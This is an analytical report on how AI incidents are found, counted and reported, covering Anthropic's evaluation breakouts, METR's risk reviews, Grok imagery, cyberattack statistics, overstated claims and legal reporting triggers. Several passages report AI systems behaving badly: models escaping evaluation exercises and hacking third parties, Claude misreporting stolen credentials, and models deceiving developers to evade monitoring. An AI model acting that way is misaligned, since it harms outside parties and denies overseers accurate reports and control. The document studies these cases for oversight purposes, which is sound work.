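METR (2026) scanned its own evaluations and reported on 31 August that it had no evidence of agents hacking third parties, though it described the scan as initial.

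Most of the rise in Anthropic's total from zero to four came from searching. All four incidents had happened before the searches that found them began, so the increase doesn't show whether incidents became more frequent during the summer. By contrast, an ordinary security alert caught AISI's case within days, and the case would probably have become known even if OpenAI had said nothing. The month in which a Meta or Google case became public doesn't show when it happened.

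Still, there may have been a real increase over a longer period. Anthropic has run cybersecurity evaluations since February 2025, but its earliest known incident dates from January 2026. Newer models may be more able or more willing to leave an exercise, but Anthropic also ran fewer such tests at first, so there were fewer chances for anything to go wrong. AISI admits that it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. Separating a real increase from better searching would require the date of each incident and the number of comparable tests run in each period.

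Adding the cases together would also be misleading because their causes overlap. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in exercises from the same partner. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (2026) cites the outlet's earlier report of "three breaches, three labs, one vendor" and argues that the problem comes more from how evaluations are supplied than from separate failures by each model. If so, the number of incidents overstates the number of independent weaknesses. A shared supplier wouldn't explain AISI's case, where the internet access was deliberate.

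The number of reported incidents also depends on which developers have the resources to search for them. The Next Web points out that almost no other developer could run a scan as large as Anthropic's. A company that reports no incidents may have safer models, or it may have searched less. Even a company that has investigated at length may report an incomplete list. Around the time of Anthropic's September assessment, researchers alleged that OpenAI's agents had used at least ten sites that the company hadn't disclosed.

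### METR's reviews

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, covers the period up to 15 July. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" in February to "low". The *Risk Report* lists as a limitation that some misalignment may appear only in particular situations and be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects. The July incidents fit this description fairly well, since Anthropic had never tested an exercise that had no intended solution within its scope and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.

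In METR's October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

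Their agreement is therefore less reassuring, because a finding of low risk is weak evidence if the method would probably produce it whether the risk was low or high. An argument from limited capability also stops holding as models improve. The review was limited too, since Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions.

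METR had much more access when it later reviewed another section, on the risk that AI could speed up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that catastrophic risk was low for the models of mid-July. But METR disagrees with Anthropic about whether those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, and thinks it plausible that they had.

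METR's investigation of the four incidents is separate from both reviews. Anthropic announced an agreement for it in September, with an initial term of eight weeks and a possible extension. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information. METR does not appear to have published the results by early December 2026. Until it does, both the new diagnosis and the conclusion that there was no fifth incident rest mainly on Anthropic's own analysis.

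## Harms that are never reported or build up from small cases

Anthropic could search for missed incidents because it had transcripts of its models' runs. Most harm from AI happens where nobody keeps such a record. The public learns of that harm only if someone notices it, connects it to AI and tells a journalist, a regulator or the company concerned.

### Why public records miss incidents

The AI Incident Database contained 1,200 incidents by October 2025. It depends on press coverage, so it usually misses incidents that journalists don't hear about or don't think are worth a story. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) warns that the database contains too few minor events and too many prominent ones. Reports can also come late, with an average delay of 170 days for the database's self-driving car incidents.

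Victims often don't know that AI was involved. Someone who loses money to a fraudulent email can't tell whether a person or a model wrote it. Some victims don't know that anything happened. Two organisations learned that Anthropic's models had attacked them only when Anthropic told them.

Gomez and colleagues point out that developers are usually the only ones able to see a danger before it causes harm, yet they have the least institutional incentive to report it. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues propose to start with mandatory reports for a narrow set of severe events and leave the rest voluntary, because broad legal duties can discourage reporting and create noise. This is sensible for severe events, but the reporting of small cases that add up to a large harm would then depend on companies' goodwill.

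Even a company that reports everything it finds sees misuse only on its own service. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. An attacker who switched to another company's model would disappear from these records. One who downloaded an open model and ran it on a private machine would not appear in any provider's records. A fall in the number of bans could therefore mean that there are fewer attackers or that some attackers have moved elsewhere.

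### Treating incidents like a disease

Public health agencies have long worked with incomplete case counts, and Abraham and colleagues borrow their methods. A count of AI incidents combines how often harm occurs for a given amount of use, how much people use the systems, and how likely anyone is to report the harm. A rise in the count could come from any of these. Instead of relying on the count, the researchers try to place each type of incident in one of six phases:

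1. *No evidenced occurrence*: nobody has recorded a case, which doesn't prove that there are none.
2. *Rare occurrence*: cases appear now and then, without sustained growth.
3. *Rapid expansion and unmitigated*: cases grow faster than use of the technology, and effective controls are not yet in place.
4. *Endemic and unmitigated*: cases settle at a high level and have become routine.
5. *Endemic and mitigated*: cases continue, but controls have made them less frequent and less severe.
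6. *Rare and mitigated*: cases are few and mild because the controls work.

Testing whether a press-based record can identify the phase requires a more complete record for comparison. California has one for autonomous vehicles. Companies that test them on public roads must report every collision to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within ten days, and must also report the miles driven. In the period both records cover, the AI Incident Database listed between 0 and 4 autonomous-vehicle incidents a month, while the DMV listed up to 22 collisions a month.

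Abraham and colleagues assigned each month to a phase twice, once from each record. The two results agreed in 15.3% of 85 months, or 13 months. Chance alone would have produced agreement in 9.7%, or about 8 months. *Cohen's kappa* measures how far agreement exceeds chance, as a share of the most it could exceed it:

(0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Kappa here was 0.062, so the phase according to the database is almost no help in predicting the phase according to the DMV. Late reporting doesn't explain the mismatch, since shifting one series by up to six months didn't produce a significant correlation either.

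Some of the disagreement was unavoidable, however. The database had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, which put those months in the first phase. The DMV record never falls into that phase because companies reported at least one collision every month, so the two records could have agreed in at most 39 months. The database also includes some incidents outside California, and the DMV figures probably include many minor bumps that no newspaper would mention. The comparison shows that press reports are a poor guide to the trend, but not how many serious crashes they missed.

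No incident database contains the mileage figures needed to calculate a rate. The number of incidents in the database stayed roughly flat, while the number per million miles appeared to fall. Abraham and colleagues conclude that more driving, not more dangerous driving, explains the number of incidents. This is plausible, but the fall in the rate is not statistically significant (p = 0.274).

The researchers got better results by reading the individual reports. These showed Waymo's first incident in California in 2016, the arrival of its competitor Cruise in 2022 and Cruise's withdrawal in 2023, which changed how much autonomous driving took place. But they did the reading themselves and had the DMV data, so it wasn't a blind test of what independent experts would find.

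There is no official record to compare with for deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio). The researchers analysed 296 incidents and adjusted for press attention and for the availability of deepfake software, which they estimated from the popularity of eight projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. The adjusted level jumped in March 2022, about a year before the raw count surged, and stayed high for the remaining 43 months. The jump persisted when they changed their model's settings. Their six-phase rules classified deepfakes as "endemic and mitigated", but the researchers used their own judgement and chose "unmitigated" because no outside intervention had been shown to reduce the underlying risk.

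### Chatbot users in mental distress

Some harms have no single event for a database to record. Gomez and colleagues call a harm a *standing condition* when it continues at a low level across a large population, with no clear beginning or end. Rules applied to each incident separately tend to miss it.

The public first heard about chatbot users in crisis through individual tragedies. In one case, the family of a US high school student sued, alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to his suicide. Such cases can show that something may be wrong, but not how many other people are in distress.

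The first large-scale figure came from OpenAI, whose *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* puts the number at 560,000 people. Gomez and colleagues round it to 500,000 and describe it as including suicidal thoughts, but OpenAI counted those separately, estimating that 0.15% of weekly users, or 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The student's case belongs in this second group. The two groups overlap, so adding the figures would count some people twice.

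OpenAI worked with clinicians to define the warning signs, then searched conversations for them. It says that catching a useful share of the real cases means accepting some false positives, and that its estimates may change materially. When a condition is this rare, even a low false-positive rate can produce more false cases than real ones. As an invented example, if 0.03% of 800 million users really show such signs, a detector that catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 0.05% of everyone else would flag 192,000 real cases and about 400,000 false ones, for a total of 0.074% of users. OpenAI doesn't give its detector's error rates, so outsiders can't rule out a similar overcount, or an undercount from a careful detector that misses half the real cases.

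The 0.07% is therefore an estimate, not a lower bound, although it implies far more cases than the press has reported. Many more people could be affected over a year than in any one week. The figure also leaves out every other chatbot.

The weekly percentage also doesn't show whether ChatGPT caused anyone's distress. People experience psychosis and mania with or without chatbots, and some of them use ChatGPT, so the figure can't distinguish users the chatbot harmed from those who were already ill or those it helped. To find out whether ChatGPT makes these conditions worse, researchers would need to compare similar people who use it more and less, or follow the same people over time. The lawsuit makes a much stronger claim about cause, but about one person.

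### Sexualised images made with Grok

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. Bloomberg's *Grok Sexual Images Draw Rebuke, France Flags Content as Illegal* (2 January 2026) reported that the results included sexualised images of minors. A reader could have concluded that the company had failed to block a few isolated cases.

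Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, analysed what Grok posted over 24 hours on 5 and 6 January. According to The Star's *Musk's Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026), she found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour. Gomez and colleagues call this the peak rate, but it is an average over one day, and later estimates are higher.

Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, used one AI model to check 525,000 of Grok's posted images for women and another to check them for sexual content. People reviewed a selection of the results. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that researches online abuse, took a random sample of 20,000 images. CCDH found 12,995 sexualised images, or 65% of the sample, and applied that rate to all 4.6 million images Grok posted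 in the period, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

| Estimate | Period | Images counted | Total | Average per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oh | 24 hours, 5–6 January | Sexually suggestive or nudifying | About 160,000 | 6,700 |
| Conger and colleagues | 9 days from 31 December | Sexualised images of women | At least 1.8 million | About 8,300 |
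| CCDH | 11 days from 29 December | Sexualised images of men, women or children | About 3 million | About 11,400 |

The differences probably come mostly from what each estimate counted. In a random sample as large as CCDH's, chance would shift the total by only about 30,000 images either way. A different definition could shift it far more, since CCDH included pictures of people in swimwear. Its estimate of 23,000 images of children is less precise because it comes from 101 images in the sample, and chance alone gives it a range of about 19,000 to 28,000.

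None of these methods can show whether the people in the pictures had consented. The OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) describes all 3 million as non-consensual, which the sampling can't establish, though very many of them clearly were. The number of victims is also unknown, because one person may appear in hundreds of images. But all three estimates cover only what Grok posted publicly. Users could still make sexual images in private through its app and website, and no outsider could count those.

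The OECD's entry also shows why counting incidents can mislead, because it treats about 3 million images as one incident. Counting each image separately would create the opposite problem, because this one case would outnumber everything else in the catalogue.

The Grok case partly contradicts the idea that people respond only to harm they have already measured. X limited the feature to paying users on 8 January, after early examples and public anger prompted it to act, and two weeks before anyone published an estimate in the millions. But Grok had posted 4.4 million images in the nine days up to then, so the restriction still came after much of the harm.

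### The rise in cyberattacks in autumn 2026

Images on a public website are fairly easy to count. Cyberattacks are harder, because victims may not notice them and rarely know what tools the attacker used.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said on 24 November that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attacks affected organisations in several sectors but doesn't say how many attacks there were. The attackers exploited weaknesses that were not new, using automated hacking software combined with cheap open models or with access from illegal resellers.

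Earlier statements had been more reassuring. On 22 September, Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that nobody had yet observed a rise in attacks comparable to the record number of software fixes. As late as 3 November, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had still not seen a matching rise in the exploitation of software flaws. Perhaps the September attacks took weeks to come to light. The statements could also all be true if existing attackers had started using AI, which would increase AI-assisted attacks without increasing the total.

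The number of attacks that defenders notice also depends on how visible they are. The NCSC says that the new tools are "noisy" and therefore easy to detect. Suppose there are 100 attacks a month, and defenders notice 30% of ordinary attacks and 60% of AI-assisted ones. If the AI-assisted share grows from 10% to 50%, the number of attacks they notice rises from 33 to 45, although the total hasn't changed. The number of AI-assisted attacks they notice rises fivefold, from 6 to 30. If attackers later adopt quieter tools, as the NCSC thinks possible, the number noticed could fall while the attacks continue.

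Japan's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission (PPC), lists reports of data breaches through unauthorised access in *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026). There were 166 reports in April, 303 in September (about 10 a day) and 830 in the first 16 days of October (about 52 a day). Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) puts the total for the whole of the previous financial year at 1,256.

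These are counts of reports, so the number of break-ins could be higher or lower. The table leaves out government bodies and most financial and telecoms companies, which report elsewhere. But a company and its contractor may both report the same breach. This could inflate the count a lot. A survey covered in Tuoi Tre News' *Data breaches via outsourced services surge in Japan* (2026) found a surge in breaches through shared services such as email distribution platforms, and one break-in at such a service could produce reports from many of its customers. The total of 260 million people affected, about twice Japan's population, also counts many people more than once.

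The table also counts reports by the month they arrived, so some of the October reports may concern earlier break-ins. On 7 October, the regulator published a warning to businesses about large leaks, *「大規模な漏えい等事案を踏まえた対応について（注意喚起）」の公表* (2026), which may have led companies to check their systems or report cases they would otherwise not have reported.

The rise in reports probably reflects a real increase in serious breaches rather than better reporting alone. Better reporting should mostly add small breaches, since large ones were already hard to hide. But companies reported 26 breaches affecting more than 100,000 people from April to July, and 45 in the first 16 days of October. The share of all reports that involved such breaches rose from 3.6% to 5.4%, although the number of victims was still unknown for 197 of the October cases. Duplicate reports about a few large break-ins could explain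 some of the increase.

AI's role in that increase is much less certain. *Double Trouble* (2026) describes many of the attacks as powered by AI tools, but the regulator's table doesn't show which tools the attackers used. To find out, investigators would have to establish when each break-in happened, how someone discovered it and what evidence there was that attackers used AI.

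## First reports about AI that were too high

Nobody has established how many of the break-ins reported in Japan in October 2026 involved AI. A year and a half earlier, the working paper *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025) had reported that AI was behind 80% of *ransomware* attacks, in which criminals typically lock an organisation's data and demand payment. MIT, which had published the paper, withdrew it about seven months later. Other early claims about AI have also turned out too high, and treating every first report as a minimum would make such errors worse.

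### The 80% ransomware figure

The paper, dated 10 April 2025, came from the MIT Sloan School of Management and the cybersecurity company Safe Security. It drew on thousands of ransomware incidents, according to Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*. TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* gives the exact figure as 80.83%.

Security researchers ridiculed the MIT Sloan ransomware study. Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* quotes one of them, Kevin Beaumont, who wrote that incident response companies still see the classic causes of break-ins, such as stolen passwords and unpatched devices. MIT removed the paper from its website around the start of November and said a revised version was coming.

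The attacks were real, but the evidence that AI played a part in them was unsound. Beaumont's objection concerns only how attackers get into systems. A criminal who enters with a stolen password may still have used a model to write the malware or the ransom note, so his evidence doesn't establish that generative AI ransomware "is not a thing". The true share of attacks in 2024 that involved AI remains unknown.

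The two decimal places in 80.83% made the figure look more reliable than it was. A sample of thousands keeps random error small, but it doesn't correct for attacks wrongly classed as AI-driven. Scaling the figure up wouldn't have helped either, since multiplying it by just 1.3 gives 105%.

### Erdős problems that already had solutions

The mathematician Paul Erdős left many unsolved problems, which Thomas Bloom, another mathematician, tracks on a website. In October 2025, the mathematician Mark Sellke posted about GPT-5's results on ten problems "listed as open" and its partial progress on eleven others. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then announced that the model had solved ten "previously unsolved" problems. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* quotes both statements.

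Bloom objected almost at once. On his site, "open" means only that he doesn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published solutions that he had missed. The Decoder reports that the researchers admitted the mistake and that most of the original posts disappeared.

Sellke accurately described the problems as "listed as open", but Weil wrongly changed this to "previously unsolved". GPT-5 had found solutions in the literature that the site's maintainer didn't know about. This result is useful as a lower bound on the model's ability to search, but it isn't evidence that the model could solve the problems itself.

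AI has since produced important original mathematics. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) cites AI-assisted progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow, and a reported formalisation of the generalised Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that the Erdős problems themselves have become a central proving ground for AI companies.

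None of this makes Weil's claim correct. He was describing what one model had done with ten particular problems, which people had already solved. Proofs from 2026 are evidence about the models that produced them. Believing the claim would also have distorted forecasts, because anyone who thought GPT-5 was already solving decades-old problems in 2025 would have underestimated the progress made over the following year.

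The correction showed only that GPT-5 hadn't solved these ten problems. Some people concluded that original mathematics was far beyond AI, and they were soon proved wrong. Similarly, the rise in AI-assisted attacks that the UK's NCSC saw in autumn 2026 doesn't show that AI was behind 80% of ransomware two years earlier.

### Anthropic's report of an espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published on 13 November 2025, described an operation the company had detected in mid-September. Anthropic was highly confident that the attackers were a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, against about thirty organisations and had got into a small number of them.

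The first version of Anthropic's report put the speed of the attack at "thousands of requests per second". A day later, Anthropic corrected this to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second". At 1,000 requests a second, the attackers would have made 3.6 million in an hour, but the corrected figure is only thousands at the peak of the attack. The original rate was therefore probably hundreds of times too high. Anthropic had had about two months to investigate, so a first public report can contain an error even when the investigation is well advanced.

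The larger claims remain in the report. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80–90% of the work, with people making perhaps four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* reported that security critics were sceptical. Anthropic's post doesn't explain what the percentage measures. AI's share could differ depending on whether one counts commands, working hours or important decisions, and people chose the targets and built the system that ran the attacks. Without a definition, outsiders can't check the figure, so it is best read as the company's own judgement.

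Claude also sometimes invented login details, or reported that it had extracted secrets when the information was public, so investigators who believed its reports would count too many thefts. But Anthropic could see only what the group did with Claude, so its investigation could still understate what the attackers did overall, even if it overstated what the AI achieved.

### Software flaws and the harm they cause

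People can also draw a wrong conclusion from a correct number. A disclosed software flaw normally receives an identifier called a *CVE* number. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports one count of 97,664 CVEs for 2026 by 14 November, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. The security company VulnCheck had counted slightly more, and one of its researchers, Josh Bressers, attributed the increase mainly to AI-driven searching.

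A flaw exists before anyone records it, and recording it helps maintainers fix it, so a doubling in recorded flaws does not mean that software has become twice as dangerous. Some of the increase is also administrative. CIS's *Security Stagflation* points out that VulnCheck has been assigning CVE numbers to a backlog of older flaws, and more organisations can now issue them, according to Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks these statistics.

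Attackers use only a small fraction of the flaws. Microsoft published 1,415 security advisories in October, and attackers were known to have exploited one of the flaws. In 2026, the number of flaws VulnCheck newly found to be exploited has stayed at about 1.4% of the number published in the same period. Flaws found with AI have been exploited at a similar rate so far. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) counted 1,061 of them and found evidence of attacks on 14, or 1.3%.

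However, a steady percentage of a growing total means more exploited flaws. VulnCheck counted 495 in the first half of 2026 and 1,363 by mid-November. If both figures use the same definition, the pace rose from just under three a day in the first half to more than six afterwards.

Other counts also rose, but by less. Published flaws rose 105% in a year, while additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws rose 37% (Hinton, 2026, *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*). Google found 141 exploited flaws from January to August, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026, *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*). That makes the monthly rate about two thirds higher. So the danger has probably grown, but the number of recorded flaws is a poor measure of how much.

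The 1.4% ratio of exploited to published flaws has been steady only recently. It was 2.7% in late 2023 and 1.9% in the first half of 2025, according to VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) and Garrity's analysis. Zero Day Clock does not divide exploited flaws by published ones, because wider access to CVE numbers raises the number published without affecting the number exploited. Garrity also warns that attackers often exploit a flaw months or years after its publication, so the many flaws published in 2026 have had little time to appear in the exploited count. The 14 exploited flaws found with AI are therefore a lower bound, and 1.3% may be well below the final share.

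### A high score and dependable performance

Humanity's First Exam, which Google researchers released in November 2026, shows how a good test result can make a model look more reliable than it is. Its 544 questions are easy for people. One is to count how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required these models to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question, their average score was 85.8%. Part of such a drop follows from arithmetic. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get four answers in a row right about 89% of the time and sixteen in a row about 61% of the time.

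Each of the five could solve at least one version of every problem, which is a lower bound on what they can do. It doesn't follow that a company could rely on one of them to get every customer's order right.

But 86% would be a misleading estimate of how reliable models are on easy questions in general. Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries, and they also looked for failures that would seem absurd. This selection probably makes the models look less reliable than they are in everyday use. Also, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, so someone who uses a model only for text would probably see fewer errors.

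### Why these claims ran high

The ransomware paper and Weil's post both overstated AI's role. The attacks had happened and the solutions were real, so anyone who checked only those facts would have missed the error.

Weil's post also left out how many problems GPT-5 had tried. It gave only the number on which the model had found solutions or made progress. Ten successes in twenty attempts would suggest a much more capable model than ten in a thousand.

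All three claims came from people who stood to gain from AI looking powerful. Safe Security sells an AI product for measuring cyber risk, and the paper ended by urging organisations to use AI for that purpose, according to Socket's *Security Community Slams MIT-Linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware*. Companies also pay to take part in the MIT programme that published it. OpenAI benefits when people believe its models can do original mathematics. Anthropic used its espionage report to argue that defenders need AI as well.

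Such interests don't make a claim false, and they don't always bias it upwards. An AI company has reason to make its products look capable and its failures look small. OpenAI's first statement about Hugging Face, for example, mentioned none of the earlier warnings. The reassuring figures about software flaws also come from sources with a commercial interest. VulnCheck and Cisco, whose Talos unit made the count Hinton reports, both sell help with deciding which flaws to fix or with blocking attacks until a fix is in place. Knowing who made a claim therefore helps somewhat in judging the direction of a possible error, but not its size.

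Claims that were easier to check seem to have been corrected sooner. Bloom knew his own list and could respond to a claim about ten problems almost immediately. Anthropic had the records of its own model and corrected the request rate in a day. Outsiders could not easily go back through thousands of ransomware incidents to look for AI, and that figure went uncorrected for about seven months. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, but a broad statistic may have gone unchallenged only because nobody could check it.

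### Whether first reports are more often too low or too high

No one appears to have systematically counted how often first reports about AI turn out to be accurate. The best-known cases can't replace such a count, since people remember them because the story changed.

Reports that were too high could be more common than they look, because they may disappear, as the ransomware paper did from MIT's website and most of the Erdős posts did from social media. When an incident turns out to be larger than it first seemed, the company may publish an update and journalists may write about it again. People also tend to notice severe cases first, which can make the early share of severe cases too high even while the total is too low.

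In the known cases, the direction of the correction tended to depend on what the report measured. Further searching at OpenAI and Anthropic mostly raised the known extent of what had happened, while the ransomware and Erdős corrections both reduced the role attributed to AI. But first reports can also overstate extent, as Anthropic's correction about its model's malicious package showed.

To find out whether first reports are more often too high or too low, researchers would have to collect them as they appear, before anyone knows how they will turn out. They would record each figure and what it measured, then follow every case for a fixed period, such as a year, including those whose figures never changed. Separate results for the number of victims, the harm done and AI's role would be more useful than one overall average, in which errors in opposite directions could cancel out. It would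 also help to record who made each claim and whether outsiders could check it, because false alarms also do harm.

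## How current escalation rules treat incomplete evidence

Someone has to act on an early report long before anyone knows whether it is too high or too low. Laws and company policies settle part of that decision in advance with a *trigger*, the condition that starts a duty to report or respond. Existing rules use three kinds:

- *Confirmed harm*: the duty starts when a listed harm has happened, such as a death.
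- *Event type*: the duty starts when a listed event happens, such as the theft of a model's weights, even if nobody knows of any harm.
- *Failure to rule out*: the duty starts when nobody can show that a danger is absent.

### Confirmed harm in EU and US law

The EU's AI Act relies mostly on confirmed harm. Article 3 defines a *serious incident* as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

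The Act allows for doubt about the cause of an incident. *Article 73* requires a company to report as soon as a link between its system and the incident is reasonably likely or, after a death, as soon as it suspects a link. The Act allows much less for doubt about whether any harm has occurred. The main exception is a *widespread infringement*, a breach of EU law that has harmed or is "likely to harm" people in several countries.

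A disruption of critical infrastructure counts as a serious incident only if it is irreversible. A company has two days to report one, but engineers may need weeks to find out whether the disruption can be reversed. A cautious company would report at once and correct the report later, while a less cautious one could argue that it doesn't yet know of a serious incident.

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, as the law firm Goodwin explains in *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It covers developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), lists four kinds of *critical safety incident*:

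- Someone accesses, changes or steals a model's weights without permission, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

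A *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. For stolen weights or loss of control, one injury is enough to trigger the law's reporting duty, but a theft of weights that causes only financial damage doesn't have to be reported unless the loss is catastrophic. Gomez and colleagues describe property damage as sufficient, but that wording comes from the law's whistleblower chapter, not its reporting duty.

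California's legislators chose these harm conditions deliberately. An analysis for the California State Assembly notes that amendments narrowed some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". A harm condition is fairly easy to check and produces few false alarms.

SB 53 also sets a shorter deadline, 24 hours instead of 15 days, for an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But this deadline applies only to critical safety incidents, and three of the four categories of critical safety incident require harm to have already occurred.

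### First reports and later corrections

In the EU, *Article 55* separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". This duty began to apply on 2 August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on serious incidents does not cover it. The details are in the EU's Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply.

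ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that, under the Code, a reasonable suspicion that a model seriously disrupted critical infrastructure is enough to start the two-day deadline. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) adds that companies that sign the Code must also look for incidents in media reports, research papers and incident databases, and give outsiders a way to report them. This is one of the few provisions that directly address how widely companies must search for incidents.

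| Rule | Deadline for the first report | Later information |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | 2 days for widespread infringements and infrastructure, 10 days for a death, 15 days otherwise | A complete report must follow an incomplete one |
| EU Code of Practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | Updates every 4 weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolution |
| SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | The developer may file an amended report |

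All three rules allow a first report to be incomplete, but only the Code sets a timetable for updates. California makes amendments optional, so a developer that reports one injury and later learns of forty has no explicit duty to correct the number. The allowance for missing facts also applies only once the reporting trigger is met.

New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. In the version the legislature had passed that June, the 72 hours could also start when a developer knew enough to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred, which leaves less room to wait for certainty.

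The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main requirements for *high-risk* AI systems to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It cites unfinished standards and delays in setting up national authorities as reasons.

The reporting duty in Article 73 has not been postponed, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and most of the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk have been postponed. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* treats the duty as in force since 2 August 2026 for AI in certain regulated products. A company could reasonably be unsure whether it has to report anything before the classification rules apply.

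### Lists of events that always count

The World Health Organization's International Health Regulations show how an event-type trigger works. Countries must report any case of smallpox, SARS, polio caused by wild virus or a new type of human influenza, even if the only patient recovers. For other outbreaks, officials answer four questions, including whether the event is unusual and whether it could spread abroad, and report the event if at least two answers are yes. They can often answer these questions before they know how many people are ill.

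The list works well partly because a laboratory can confirm the diseases on it. Smallpox no longer occurs naturally, so a single confirmed case is always important. Such a list is harder to write for AI. The theft of model weights is a fairly clear event, but "loss of control" could describe an agent that ignores one instruction to stop or an agent that copies itself to servers its developer can't reach. If a term is vague, the people applying the list have to judge severity themselves, which the list was supposed to make unnecessary.

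The same difficulty affects SB 53's category for models that deceive their developers. Gomez and colleagues consider it the only trigger in the two main AI laws that doesn't require confirmed harm. But the deception must also show a materially higher catastrophic risk, so a developer has to judge how serious the behaviour is before knowing whether to report it.

Another approach is to group small incidents. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires banks and other financial companies to add up computer incidents with the same root cause. Its thresholds include disruption to more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients, a duration of more than 24 hours, and losses above €100,000. These are easier to measure than a breach of fundamental rights, and the loss threshold is much lower than California's $1 billion.

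Suppose a faulty update causes ten outages at a bank with two million clients, and each outage affects a different 12,000 clients. Together the outages affect 120,000 clients, which is above the client threshold, but no single outage reaches it. If the bank judged each outage separately, it would never reach the threshold, however many such outages occurred.

Early evidence often looks mild because people see the parts of an incident separately. Grouping addresses this, but it depends on knowing the cause, and the first explanation is often wrong. It also requires someone to have recorded the earlier incidents. For AI, the records are often spread across several companies, so a shared cause may not be visible to any of them.

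### When a company cannot rule a danger out

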